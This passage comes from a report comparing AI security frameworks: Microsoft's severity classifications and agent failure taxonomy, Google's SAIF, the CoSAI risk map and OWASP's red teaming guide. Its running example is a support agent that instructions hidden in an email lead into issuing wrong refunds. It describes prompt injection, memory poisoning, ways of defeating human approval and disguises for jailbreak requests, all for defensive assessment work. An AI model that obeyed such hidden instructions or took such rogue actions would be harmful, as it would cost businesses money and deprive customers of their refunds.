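| Critical | Handles data under legal or industry rules, such as payment card data; could contribute to physical harm; supports water, power or health services |
| High | Handles confidential information; a compromise would have a large but limited effect on the business |
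| Medium | Supports work that is not critical to the business |
| Low | Isn't in production and has no information about production models |
| Informational | Uses unclassified data from a vetted source |

The support agent reads customers' emails and orders, so its level is at least high, and critical if those messages include card details. The levels overlap because Microsoft lists sensitive personal data under both critical and high. Like NVIDIA's MR grades, the level describes the system before anyone has found a flaw in it.

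The guidance considers likelihood separately, based mainly on whether an attacker can reach the model and whether suitable techniques are available. A sample matrix rates five types of attack, the same ones as in NVIDIA's list of model vulnerabilities. For example, it rates poisoning as low likelihood and high impact, and extraction as the reverse. The guidance gives no formula for combining the ratings. Microsoft lets each organisation decide how to respond, which may mean accepting a risk or using a different control from the one in the guidance. It asks organisations to document any advice they can't follow, which gives GRC staff a record of exceptions.

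Prompt injection isn't in the matrix, so an assessor who relied on the 2021 list could give the support agent a severity level without considering what happens when it reads a malicious email. The guidance is still useful for checking whether an organisation manages its data and models carefully, but it should be used with a newer threat model.

### How the MSRC rates a vulnerability

The MSRC rates individual flaws. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced the AI version of its bug bar as a common framework for outside researchers and the company's own engineers. The AI version extended the existing bug bar without changing how ordinary flaws are classified. Stealing a model through a badly configured storage account, for example, is still classified as information disclosure. The forged requests in the video application would also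 come under the existing rules.

Microsoft has since revised the document and retitled it *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. The current version has four levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low.

| Vulnerability | Severity |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection or altered input that exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
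| The same, but a user has to click at least once | Important |
| Copying a model through its normal interface | Critical for a confidential model, Important for a general one, Low for a public one |
| Recovering another user's input | Important for confidential input, otherwise Low |
| Reconstructing training data, or inferring sensitive details about a record in it | Important for confidential data, Moderate for general data, Low for public data |
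| Inferring whether a record was in the training data, or the overall make-up of that data | Moderate for confidential data, otherwise Low |

NVIDIA's term for "altered input" is evasion. Confidential, general and public are Microsoft's own data classes, so an outsider may not know which one applies. Microsoft rates copying a confidential model as Critical here, although the 2021 matrix gave extraction a low impact. The two ratings don't necessarily conflict, because a company that sells access to its models has more to lose if one is copied than a company that uses a model to sort its mail.

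The levels don't correspond to fixed CVSS scores either. Tripwire's *Understanding Microsoft's CVSS v3.1 ratings and severity scores* estimates equivalent scores from a typical vulnerability at each level, and gives a range of 7.8 to 9.5 for Important. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that buyers shouldn't treat Microsoft's labels as interchangeable with CVSS scores.

The 2023 version listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, but Microsoft now says it is not one. The current tables also omit the 2023 category for tampering with a model during training. In 2023 Microsoft did not count a manipulated answer as a vulnerability if only the attacker saw it, and the current Critical and Important levels for prompt injection likewise require harm to another user.

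Microsoft lists harmful content separately, in categories such as hate speech, election integrity, fairness and malicious uses. It decides only whether a report is in or out of scope for investigation and doesn't give it a severity level. A report of the image generator's gender bias would presumably fall under fairness. The red team can use its ontology to describe the bias and the forged requests in the same format, but Microsoft can't rank one against the other. A new severity scale may fill part of this gap. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed one in June 2026 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and is drafting it with Microsoft and other companies.

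### Rating the wrong refund

Microsoft wrote the classification for its own products, but the retailer can use it too. The hidden text in the email makes the model use a privileged tool, and nobody has to click anything because the agent opens the email automatically. If the email diverts another customer's refund, the finding is Critical.

The wording is harder to apply if the fraudster uses his own order. Suppose he gets the agent to send his refund to a friend's account, then complains that it never arrived, so the retailer pays again. The retailer loses money, but the fraudster hasn't acted on behalf of another user. An assessor could argue that he misused the retailer's authority and keep the Critical rating, or read the text literally and look for a lower one.

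Two assessors are still more likely to agree using the MSRC's table than NVIDIA's hazard formula, which gave scores of 6 and 32 for the same finding. The table bases severity on what the attacker gains and whether a user has to do anything, both of which are fairly clear. But like the formula, it doesn't account for the $200 limit. It also omits the 30% success rate, though Microsoft says that it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, rates severity numerically instead.

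Microsoft says in its severity classification for online services, the equivalent of its AI classification, that it always prioritises repairs of Important and Critical issues. The line between Important and Moderate may therefore matter more to an engineer than the line between Important and Critical. The AI classification doesn't set repair deadlines or specify when a finding should block a release or who may accept the risk. The retailer would have to add such rules, for instance that it switches off the refund tool after a Critical finding until the flaw is repaired.

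The severity rating helps determine whether outside researchers get paid. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) introduced rewards of up to $5,000 for Moderate vulnerabilities in its consumer Copilot products, because even these can have significant effects. Microsoft has said that reports of prompt injection that affects only the attacker typically earn nothing. Researchers have less reason to look for problems that earn nothing, so the exclusions influence which problems Microsoft learns about.

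AI tools have increased the number of reported flaws, but Microsoft says in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) that it is not changing its bug bar or its criteria for requiring a repair "at this time". Severity still depends on real-world impact and how easily somebody could exploit the flaw. The company advises customers to set priorities by exposure and impact instead of by the number of vulnerabilities.

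### New ways for agents to fail

The red team has changed its own documents more than the MSRC has. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a catalogue of ways in which agents can fail, covering both safety and security. The first version relied heavily on interviews and threat modelling. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes version 2.0, which draws on 12 months of tests on working agents and adds seven failure modes:

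| New failure mode | What goes wrong | Is the support agent exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside plugin, prompt template or tool description contains hostile instructions | Yes, if the retailer uses outside components |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | Yes, through email |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent presents a false identity or inflated permissions, and nothing checks them | No, as long as it works alone |
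| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An image or screen contains instructions that people don't notice | No, it doesn't operate a screen |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session distorts later steps | Yes, in long exchanges |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Attackers exploit the way tools connect to the model | Depends on how the retailer connected them |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Yes, if it answers customers |

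The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Microsoft counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.

The refund finding fits cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, which was already a category in the first version. The testers often combined it with memory poisoning, another category from the first version, which matches the persist stage of NVIDIA's kill chain. Microsoft reports that a single successful injection can affect later sessions. The estimate of 300 wrong refunds from a thousand hostile emails was based on the assumption that each email could cause only one, but an email that alters the agent's notes could lead to many more.

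The testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. This matters because the MSRC lowers a prompt injection's rating from Critical to Important if it requires a click. The retailer could get that lower rating by making a clerk approve every refund, but a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day may stop reading them. Microsoft recommends generating the summary that the clerk sees from the actual tool call, not from the agent's description. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo.

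The two parts of Microsoft also seem to disagree about leaked system details. The MSRC doesn't consider extracting a system prompt to be a vulnerability, but the new taxonomy lists the disclosure of tool names, approval rules and the structure of the system prompt as a failure mode in its own right. Microsoft says that many of its most damaging attacks depended on extracting such details, often just by asking the agent for them. Both positions can be reasonable, since a leaked prompt may do no harm by itself but still show an attacker what to try next. A retailer that discards every report the MSRC would reject could therefore lose its record of an attack's early steps. It would do better to record the disclosure as a weakness in the red team's format and link it to any finding that relies on it.

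The update has the same problem with evidence as the 2025 white paper. Microsoft uses phrases such as "very high frequency" to describe how often it saw each failure, but doesn't give the number of engagements or agents. The order of the failures may be informative, but readers can't derive probabilities from it. Microsoft recommends using the taxonomy for threat modelling, not as a compliance checklist.

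Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, reports that Microsoft has similarly reorganised its internal Responsible AI Standard around different parts of the technology, including models, platform services and applications.

### Automated attacks and their reports

Software can do much of the repetitive work in an assessment. In 2024 Microsoft announced PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, an open-source toolkit that creates hostile prompts, sends them to a system and scores the answers. Microsoft then built it into a commercial service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, and released a preview in April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

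According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the service starts with a set of harmful requests for each type of risk. Because a model may refuse requests written in plain language, the service also disguises them, for example by reversing the characters, encoding the text or spreading the request over several messages. Another model judges each answer. The service reports the attack success rate on a scorecard, by type of risk and attack technique. Microsoft intends the scorecard to help a team decide whether a system is ready to launch.

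In a small example from Microsoft, a developer ran the same application on three models, and the attacks succeeded 0% of the time with gpt-4o-mini, 2% with llama3.1:8b and 12.5% with hermes3:3b. These are old models, and the comparison wasn't entirely even because Microsoft hosted gpt-4o-mini behind a content filter that caught many of the attacks. The other two ran through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The 0% score therefore reflects the model and the filter together, and might not hold if the developer moved the application elsewhere.

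The first scorecards covered hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, so they would not have revealed the wrong refund. In November 2025 Microsoft added tests for whether an agent leaks sensitive data, departs from its task, performs a prohibited action or obeys instructions hidden in documents and emails. Microsoft lists financial transactions as an example of actions that an owner may want to prohibit or restrict. The service drafts a list of such actions, and a person has to confirm or edit it before the tests run. The retailer could add "refund an account that does not match the order". This is a good arrangement because a general-purpose tool doesn't come with the retailer's rules.

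The result would still differ from the testers' 12 in 40. Microsoft warns that the service uses synthetic data and that its mock tools can return this data but can't imitate how real tools behave. A run might show that the agent requested a forbidden refund, but not whether the retailer's refund program would have paid it. The judging model can also make mistakes, so Microsoft recommends reviewing results before acting on them. The runs represent only hostile users. The score largely leaves out benign actors, whose inclusion makes the red team's ontology so broad, so the retailer would not learn how often ordinary customers cause the same error.

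Outside testers found similar strengths and weaknesses in the underlying toolkit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for agentic AI red teaming* praises its automation, scoring and logging, but finds it limited at tracking an agent's state and analysing behaviour over long periods. Those limits matter for an agent that keeps notes between sessions. Microsoft's own red team doesn't think automation can replace people. It points out that language models are less reliable judges in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and that human testers need to know the culture in which people will use a system.

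*Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced two more open-source tools from Microsoft in May 2026. Clarity is meant to be used before a team writes any code. It asks what the team is trying to achieve, uses several AI reviewers to suggest what could go wrong, and records the decisions in plain text files. It can also produce a summary for people who weren't involved. Microsoft says that its most expensive safety failures almost always result from design decisions that nobody questioned early on, such as giving an agent access to a particular tool. If the retailer had used Clarity, it might have had to explain why an agent that reads email from strangers should be able to send money.

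RAMPART is for engineers building an agent. It uses PyRIT's attacks but turns each finding into a test that runs automatically whenever the software changes. The retailer's engineers could store the hostile email, connect the test to the agent and check whether the agent called the refund tool with the wrong account. If a new model or prompt brings the problem back, the test can stop the release.

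RAMPART can also repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe results, such as the 80% in Microsoft's example. The support agent was safe in 28 of 40 attempts, or 70%, so it would fail. But if the true rate of wrong refunds is 30% and the engineers run the test only ten times, the unrepaired agent has about a 38% chance of reaching 80% by luck. Even an agent that is safe 80% of the time isn't safe enough to handle refunds, because ten hostile emails would have an 89% chance of producing at least one wrong payment. The retailer could accept such a threshold for the model's behaviour only if the refund program also checked the account. That check is ordinary code, so the engineers can require it to pass every time.

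## Google's Secure AI Framework: assessment by questionnaire

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes an assessment that a company can complete by answering 13 questions on a website, without interacting with the system, whereas NVIDIA and Microsoft organise their frameworks around people who attack systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) dates SAIF's release to 8 June 2023. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), a Google report from July 2023, also places the launch in June. The questionnaire followed on 24 October 2024, when *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) presented it as a way to turn a conceptual framework into a checklist.

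SAIF began as six broad elements, which Google derived from its practices in ordinary software security:

| Element | What it could mean for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Extend existing security foundations to AI | Protect the agent's payment key like any other key |
| Include AI in detection and response | Watch its emails and refunds for anything unusual |
| Automate defences | Switch off the refund tool after a burst of suspicious payments |
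| Use consistent controls across the organisation | Apply the same payment rules to the agent and to clerks |
| Adapt controls through testing and feedback | Send the hostile email again after every change |
| Consider AI risks within the business process | Work out what wrong refunds would cost |

These elements are sensible but too general for an assessor to check. For the first, Google suggests adapting defences against SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. The comparison is doubtful because the standard defence separates commands from data, which a language model can't do.

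### The risk map and its two roles

Google's *SAIF Map* is more specific. The diagram divides AI development into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The top half is mainly for model consumers, Google's term for organisations that use models to build products. The bottom half is for model creators, who train or fine-tune models. The retailer is a consumer and its supplier is a creator, but a company can be both.

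The map contains 15 risks. For each one, Google's *Risks* suggests controls and states who can put them in place:

| Who can mitigate the risk | Risks |
|---|---|
| Creators | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data; model source tampering; excessive data handling (keeping or sharing more user data than policy allows) |
| Creators and consumers | Model exfiltration (theft of the model); model deployment tampering; prompt injection; model evasion; sensitive data disclosure; inferred sensitive data (correct guesses about people) |
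| Consumers | Denial of ML service (overloading the system); model reverse engineering (copying a model through queries); insecure integrated component (a flaw in connected software); insecure model output; rogue actions (unintended actions by an agent) |

Google's map communicates risk mainly through these roles. It shows which company should deal with a problem, whereas NVIDIA's shows which team within a company should hear about it. The retailer can see that it is at least partly responsible for 11 of the risks and should ask its supplier about the other four. The wrong refund is a rogue action, which Google assigns to consumers alone, so the retailer shouldn't just wait for a better model.

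Google's map assigns the risk of excessive data handling to creators, which is questionable. Google's definition covers users' queries and conversations, and its example is Samsung, which banned ChatGPT after discovering that private source code had leaked through prompts. The support agent's notes also contain customers' data, and the retailer decides how long to keep them. If the retailer relied on the map, it might leave this risk to its supplier.

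### From answers to risks

The first question in Google's *Risk Self Assessment* is about how the organisation uses generative AI models, and people can choose more than one answer. The other 12 are yes-or-no questions, and each affects one or more risks:

| Question, in short | Risks it affects |
|---|---|
| Do you keep sensitive, unauthorised and malicious data out of your models? | Unauthorised training data, inferred sensitive data |
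| Can you detect and repair harmful changes to training, tuning or evaluation data? | Data poisoning |
| Do you use sensitive user data for training, tuning or evaluation? | Sensitive data disclosure |
| Do you handle user data from your applications according to consent and policy? | Excessive data handling, sensitive data disclosure |
| Do you have a complete inventory of models, datasets and code? | Data poisoning, model source tampering, model exfiltration |
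| Do you have robust access controls on models, datasets and code? | Data poisoning, model source tampering, model exfiltration |
| Would you detect tampering with data, models or code? | Data poisoning, model source tampering |
| Do you check the underlying software and hardware for vulnerabilities? | Data poisoning, model source tampering, model exfiltration, model deployment tampering |
| Do you protect applications and models against large-scale malicious queries? | Denial of ML service, model reverse engineering |
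| Do you use secure-by-default designs in connected applications? | Insecure integrated component |
| Do you perform adversarial testing and training? | Prompt injection, model evasion, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data, insecure model output |
| Do you build or deploy agents? | Prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure, rogue actions |

The website immediately produces a report with one list of risks relevant to the organisation and another of risks it has mitigated. Each entry has a short description, controls that may help, and the questions it is based on, so an engineer who disagrees can see which answer to challenge. The report has no severity levels or priorities. It also doesn't explain how Google combines the answers when one is reassuring and another isn't.

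### The support agent's report

Suppose the retailer completes the questionnaire after the 40 attempts. Most of the questions about training data are for its supplier, although any customer emails that the retailer used in acceptance tests would count as evaluation data. Its other answers might be:

- Nobody has decided how long the agent may keep its notes, which raises excessive data handling and sensitive data disclosure.
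- Anybody can send the agent any number of emails, which raises denial of ML service and model reverse engineering.
- The refund program accepts whatever account the agent gives it, which raises insecure integrated component.
- The retailer uses an agent, which raises prompt injection and rogue actions, and sensitive data disclosure again.

This makes seven relevant risks, and three of them (prompt injection, the insecure component and rogue actions) describe the refund finding quite well. The retailer could have had these warnings before it paid for any tests. But the report gives equal weight to reverse engineering of the supplier's model, and an executive would have to know already that this matters much less to a retailer.

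Before the 40 attempts, the retailer would have had to answer no to the question about adversarial testing, which would have made model evasion and insecure model output relevant. Now it can truthfully answer yes. Both risks depend only on this question, so they presumably move to the mitigated list. The retailer's report then looks better than before, even though the testing showed that its agent obeys a hostile email 30% of the time.

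The reverse can happen with rogue actions. Whether that risk is listed as relevant depends only on whether the organisation uses agents, so it would presumably stay on the list even after engineers made the refund program check every account.

### SAIF for agents

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, May 2025) named rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure as the key risks of agents. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 6 October 2025) announced SAIF 2.0, which added a risk map for agents. It also gave three principles: an agent needs well-defined human controllers, its powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning.

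Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into parts. The application collects instructions and other data, and a perception component has to distinguish the user's commands from untrusted text. A reasoning core of one or more models plans the work and revises the plan as results arrive. Orchestration connects this core to memory, tools and documents, and rendering formats the output for display. The support agent's notes belong under memory. Google warns that hostile text stored there can cause persistent attacks and that developers must keep different users' data apart.

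Google counts accidents, such as an agent emailing the wrong "Mike", as rogue actions. Microsoft similarly includes benign actors in its threat model. Hostile instructions can also take effect long after the agent reads them. Google's example is a calendar invitation that makes an agent open the front door whenever the user later says an unrelated word. Testers who stop watching after the support agent has answered one email would miss such an attack.

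Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions about the controls on an agent. The report shows both key risks and sorts the controls into those in place and those that need consideration. The retailer could reasonably claim five of the seven:

| Control | The retailer's answer | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authorisation | The agent has its own account and can use only its own tools | Yes |
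| Observability | Logs record its emails, replies and refunds | Yes |
| User control | Nobody approves refunds up to $200 | No |
| Built-in model safety | The supplier trained the model to resist prompt injection | Yes |
| In-tool guardrails | The refund tool has a $200 limit | Yes |
| Input and output screening | Nothing screens emails for hidden instructions | No |
| Testing | Testers sent 40 hostile emails | Yes |

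Google asks whether anyone has tested the agent, but doesn't ask for the result. The answer about guardrails is also true but misleading, because the refund tool has a limit but lacks the check that would stop the attack.

For user control, *Focus on Agents* recommends that the user approve any action that alters user data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. The questionnaire's explanation mentions only state-changing or irreversible actions "with high consequences", which may not include a $40 refund. Both recommendations work best for a personal assistant, whose user has good reason to prevent mistakes. The support agent's user may be the fraudster, so approval would have to come from the retailer's staff.

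### What the answers are worth

A questionnaire is cheap, can't damage a live system, and covers practices that an attack might never reveal. For example, forty hostile emails won't show whether the retailer keeps customers' data longer than they agreed to. The question about a complete inventory might also uncover the problem from NVIDIA's tabletop exercise, in which nobody knew which models used which data.

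The report's accuracy depends on the knowledge and honesty of the person who answers. Google doesn't define "robust" access controls or ask for evidence of them, so two managers at the same company could produce different reports. Google also doesn't collect the answers, which protects companies' privacy but prevents Google from using them to find out whether companies with fewer relevant risks have fewer incidents.

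Google offers the tool for information only, as a way to start conversations. Google's *Why SAIF?* advises governance staff to discuss the report with technical teams and then audit the controls. A buyer who receives a completed questionnaire should ask for the audit as well. Google also has a commercial interest in the answers, because Google Cloud connects the questions to its own services, including red teaming by Mandiant, its security consultancy.

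### Google's AI red team

Red teaming can show whether the controls work. Fabian and Crisp call it "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox", alongside penetration tests, audits and secure development. They define red teaming narrowly, as simulating an entire attack by someone with a specific goal. They call the search for prompts that make a model misbehave "adversarial testing" and expect the engineers who build a product to do enough of it themselves. Google would probably describe the 40 attempts on the support agent as adversarial testing. A red team exercise would start with a fraudster who wants money, and would also test whether the payments staff noticed the attack.

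The team's four goals are to assess what an attack would do to users and products, try to bypass new defences, help defenders detect and respond to attacks, and make developers and managers aware of the risks. Its 2023 report describes six types of attack: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and exfiltration. One example closely resembles the refund finding. A fraudster uses white text to hide from the reader of an email an instruction to classify the message as legitimate, which an AI filter may follow, and the fraudster loses nothing if the attempt fails.

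*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) explains how an attack exercise works. The team decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then plans the steps. It may attack only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. It also may not touch real customer data, so it creates synthetic accounts to attack. Testers keep a detailed log, which defenders use to tell the exercise from a real attack and later to see what they missed. The team shares the results with the people who need to act on them, in the form of attack narratives (accounts of what happened).

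The retailer could copy most of this by inventing a customer, an order and a bank account. But its supplier owns the model, so it couldn't copy the ownership rule unchanged and would need either the supplier's permission or a narrower scope.

An exercise can also test an answer such as "we keep logs". Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, warns that an attacker's AI agents may achieve their goals before an analyst can read the alert. He advises red teams to build their own attacking agents, starting with agents for single tasks such as reconnaissance and later connecting them to carry out a complete attack. At the retailer, such an exercise might show that the logs recorded every wrong refund but nobody looked at them until the next morning.

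Google's accounts are more useful for planning a red team exercise than for judging how secure its products are. The three reports don't give the number of exercises, the severity of the findings or the share that engineers fixed.

### CoSAI's risk map

Google no longer develops the risk map alone. In July 2024, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced an industry forum that would build on SAIF. CoSAI now has more than 45 partner organisations, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *Addressing What’s Next in Securing Enterprise AI*. *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (CoSAI, 2025) announced the transfer of the map's data on 16 September 2025, about three weeks before SAIF 2.0. CoSAI publishes its version as the CoSAI Risk Map.

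CoSAI's design note *Metadata Mappings* (November 2025) has since added detail on 15 risks and 8 controls. It connects them to other frameworks and gives the lifecycle stage, the type of impact and the access an attacker needs. The retailer could use the access information to set priorities, starting with risks that an outsider can exploit just by sending an email. CoSAI describes the research as "best-effort", so users should check important entries.

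CoSAI's *Risk Map* also replaces Google's two roles with seven, which it calls personas, including model provider and application developer. It separates who owns a control from who is exposed to a risk, whereas Google's map lists only who can mitigate the risk. In the case of the wrong refund, the retailer owns the missing check, but a customer may be left without the money. CoSAI's *Secure AI Tooling* also describes the map but names only Google's two roles, so citations of the map should specify the version.

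People can read the map as tables or use an interactive explorer to find the risks and controls for their persona. CoSAI also provides data files for use in GRC software and automated development checks. Omar Santos, co-chair of CoSAI's governing board, has proposed applying the map in four phases. CoSAI summarises these as running from a risk assessment for each persona to security checks within software development.

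CoSAI's other work includes principles for secure agents (July 2025), frameworks for signing models and responding to incidents (November 2025), and a guide to securing MCP (January 2026). *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) announced two more papers on 6 May. Later that month CoSAI presented a framework for deciding who is responsible when AI goes wrong. The retailer and its supplier would benefit from settling that question in their contract before a customer complains about a missing refund.

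## OWASP's red teaming guide and manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) comes from a community project, whereas NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google wrote their frameworks mainly from experience with their own products. The guide is for any organisation that uses generative AI, whether it trained the model or rents it. Its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text, so the retailer could paste parts of it into a contract with a testing firm.

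OWASP (2025) announced the guide as a structured, risk-based methodology, but the guide's introduction describes it as a high-level primer. The guide's advice on techniques is mostly short lists, and OWASP left the detailed procedures for later documents.

### Three aims and a wider adversary

OWASP gives red teaming three main aims: the operator's security, the users' safety, and the users' trust. For the support agent, security means a fraudster can't take the retailer's money. Safety means the agent doesn't harm customers, for instance by telling one to keep using a faulty heater. Trust means customers can rely on what it tells them about their orders.

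OWASP expands the term "adversary", which security testers usually apply to people, to include the model itself and its output. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the agent invents a deadline of 60 days when the shop allows 30. She may lose her refund even though nobody attacked the agent. Microsoft would call her a benign actor. OWASP treats the false answer as a problem to look for in its own right, so testers have to check the agent's answers to ordinary questions as well as send it hostile emails.

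OWASP describes a test of a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot. Without trying to trick the chatbot, the testers asked it in both Japanese and English about the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers. When they asked in English, it answered with the law of English-speaking countries, which could get a tourist in Japan into serious trouble.

Such a broad definition makes it easy for a buyer and a testing firm to misunderstand each other, so OWASP asks everyone involved to agree on the scope and objectives first. It also accepts that separate teams may handle the security and responsible AI parts. It warns that AI red teaming has limited value in an organisation that doesn't yet develop ordinary software securely.

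### Choosing what to test

When a company has several AI systems, OWASP ranks them for testing by how critical they are to the business. It gives priority to systems that outsiders can reach, that handle sensitive data or that trigger business actions. If the retailer also had a classifier that sorts product photos, it could test the support agent first, because the agent meets all three criteria.

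Testers should then talk to the people who own the risks. Risk managers can explain how much loss the retailer would tolerate, and the system's owner knows what would do the most damage. In OWASP's example, the owners fear the theft of a custom model, so the testers include it in the scope. The retailer rents its model, so it would probably worry more about refunds and customer data. OWASP also recommends consulting ordinary users, subject experts and members of groups the system might affect. A refund clerk who has seen years of fraudulent claims may suggest better attacks than a machine-learning researcher.

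The retailer also has to decide how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test, they know only what an outsider knows. In a gray-box test, they get some inside information, such as the agent's instructions, its list of tools and its logs. An assumed-breach test starts as if an attacker has already got in. OWASP thinks gray-box and assumed-breach tests may be more useful for AI deeply built into a business process.

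This is probably true of the support agent. Black-box testers would see only its replies, so they might not notice that it had copied their text into its notes. Gray-box testers could read the notes. An assumed-breach test could begin with hostile text already in the notes and show how much damage follows, but it wouldn't show how likely an outsider is to get such text into them. The retailer could reasonably order a gray-box test with one assumed-breach exercise.

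OWASP says the scope should list what the test excludes. It illustrates the danger of a narrow scope with attacks on Microsoft Copilot that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most of these attacks exploited weak search permissions around the model, so testing the model alone would have missed them.

### The four phases

OWASP divides the assessment itself into four phases, each with a checklist.

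In the model phase, testers examine the model by itself. They could instruct it never to refund an unknown account, then give it an email ordering such a refund and count how often it tries to issue one. They would then produce what OWASP calls a robustness assessment, which describes how well the model withstands hostile input. The supplier may have run similar tests, but not with the retailer's instructions.

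The implementation phase covers what the developer adds to guide or restrict the model, such as system prompts, filters and searchable documents. Testers could hide an instruction in the retailer's internal returns policy, then ask an innocent question that makes the agent look up the policy. The deliverable could be a table of the guardrails that each attack got past.

In the system phase, testers examine the other components and how they interact with the model. For example, they could send a forged request directly to the refund program, with an account that doesn't match the order. If the program issues the refund, testers should send its owner the request, the response and a description of the missing check. One attempt is enough because this test doesn't involve the model.

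The runtime phase covers people and business processes while the system is in use. For agents, OWASP includes tests for a "checker out of the loop", a supervisor who doesn't learn that the agent has done something unsafe. Testers could set off 20 suspicious refunds in an hour and see whether the payments staff receive an alert and act on it. OWASP expects the deliverable to contain examples of failed alerts and recommendations for making alerts more reliable.

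OWASP doesn't list deliverables for the implementation and system phases, so buyers should specify them in the contract.

The refund finding involves all four phases. The model follows the email's instructions, no filter stops it, the refund program pays, and perhaps nobody notices. Testing each phase separately shows where a fix would help most. OWASP illustrates the same point with an attack in which a manipulated model writes an image link with private data in the web address. The data reaches the attacker when the application loads the image. Developers can restrict the model's output and make the application clean up web addresses. Testers can then measure how much danger the model's weakness still poses in practice.

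The four checklists have more than 200 items, and some overlap. Limits on the number of requests, for example, appear in three of the phases. Other items, such as checking graphics processor activity for information leaks, don't apply to a company that rents its model. OWASP expects readers to pick the items that suit them, so an assessor who claims to have "followed the OWASP guide" might have done 20 tests or 150, and a buyer should ask how many were done.

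### A scope and rules for the support agent

A short scope statement for the retailer might read:

> This assessment will help the head of payments decide whether to raise the support agent's refund limit from $200 to $500. The testers will examine a copy of the agent, including its mailbox and filters, order search, document search, notes and refund program. They will try to divert refunds, obtain other customers' data and plant instructions in the notes. They will also check whether ordinary emails lead to wrong refunds and whether staff notice suspicious payments. They will not test the supplier's servers, the live payment system or the retailer's other software, and they will not phone or visit staff. The testers will list in the report any part of this scope they did not cover.

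OWASP sorts the topics for the rules of engagement into operational guidelines, safety controls and ethical boundaries, but provides no model wording. The retailer could fill them in like this:

| Topic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test environment | The copy has the live agent's model version, prompts and permissions, but only invented customers. It can email only the testers and can't move real money. |
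| Tools and techniques | Testers may use email, a browser and the scanning tools named in the contract. They send at most 200 emails an hour. |
| Permissions | The retailer, the model's supplier and the email provider agree in writing before the first test. |
| Data handling | Testers who come across a real customer's data stop, keep only enough to prove the problem, and tell the retailer. |
| Documentation | Testers record every attempt, including failures, with the email, time, model version, tool calls and result. |
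| Rollback | Testers restore the agent's notes to the same starting state before every counted attempt. |
| Emergencies | Either side can stop the test. Testers must stop if a message or payment leaves the test environment. |
| Escalation | Testers immediately phone the head of security about any serious flaw that the live agent probably shares. |
| Content | Testers don't use threats, insults or real people's names. |

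Two of these rules also affect the statistics. If the testers recorded only successes, they would know they got 12 wrong refunds but not how many attempts that took. Without the rollback rule, one successful email could alter the notes and make later attempts succeed too. The testers might then report a 30% success rate for an attack that worked only once on its own.

OWASP also asks for "deconfliction", a way for defenders to tell the test from a real attack. This makes it harder to check whether staff notice suspicious payments, because staff who expect a test will be more alert. The retailer could solve this by telling only one person on the payments team, a senior manager.

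### Severity, findings and escalation

OWASP suggests four severity levels, but expects each organisation to define its own. The right-hand column shows how the retailer might do so:

| Level | OWASP's general description | A possible definition for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Immediate safety or security risk that needs immediate attention | An outsider can take money or read another customer's data without help from staff |
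| High | Significant ethical or operational impact that needs a rapid response | The same harm, but only if a clerk approves it or the attacker has inside access |
| Medium | Notable concern that needs a planned repair | The agent gives a false answer that could cost a customer money |
| Low | Minor issue to track | The agent reveals harmless details of how it works |

Two assessors could use OWASP's severity descriptions and rate the wrong refund differently. One could call it critical because it is a security risk that exists now, while the other could call it medium because each loss is at most $200 and the engineers can plan a repair. The descriptions partly define severity by how quickly somebody should respond, which is what the assessor is trying to work out. The finding is clearly critical under the retailer's own definitions, but another retailer could write different ones, so two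 companies' "critical" findings aren't comparable.

OWASP is more specific about what a finding should contain: the test case, the evidence, an assessment of the impact and recommended fixes. For the wrong refund, the test case is the exact email, the route it took and the model version. The evidence is the log of all 40 attempts. The impact assessment should mention the $200 limit, the number of emails an attacker could send and whether a customer would be left without the money. The main recommendation is to add the missing account check.

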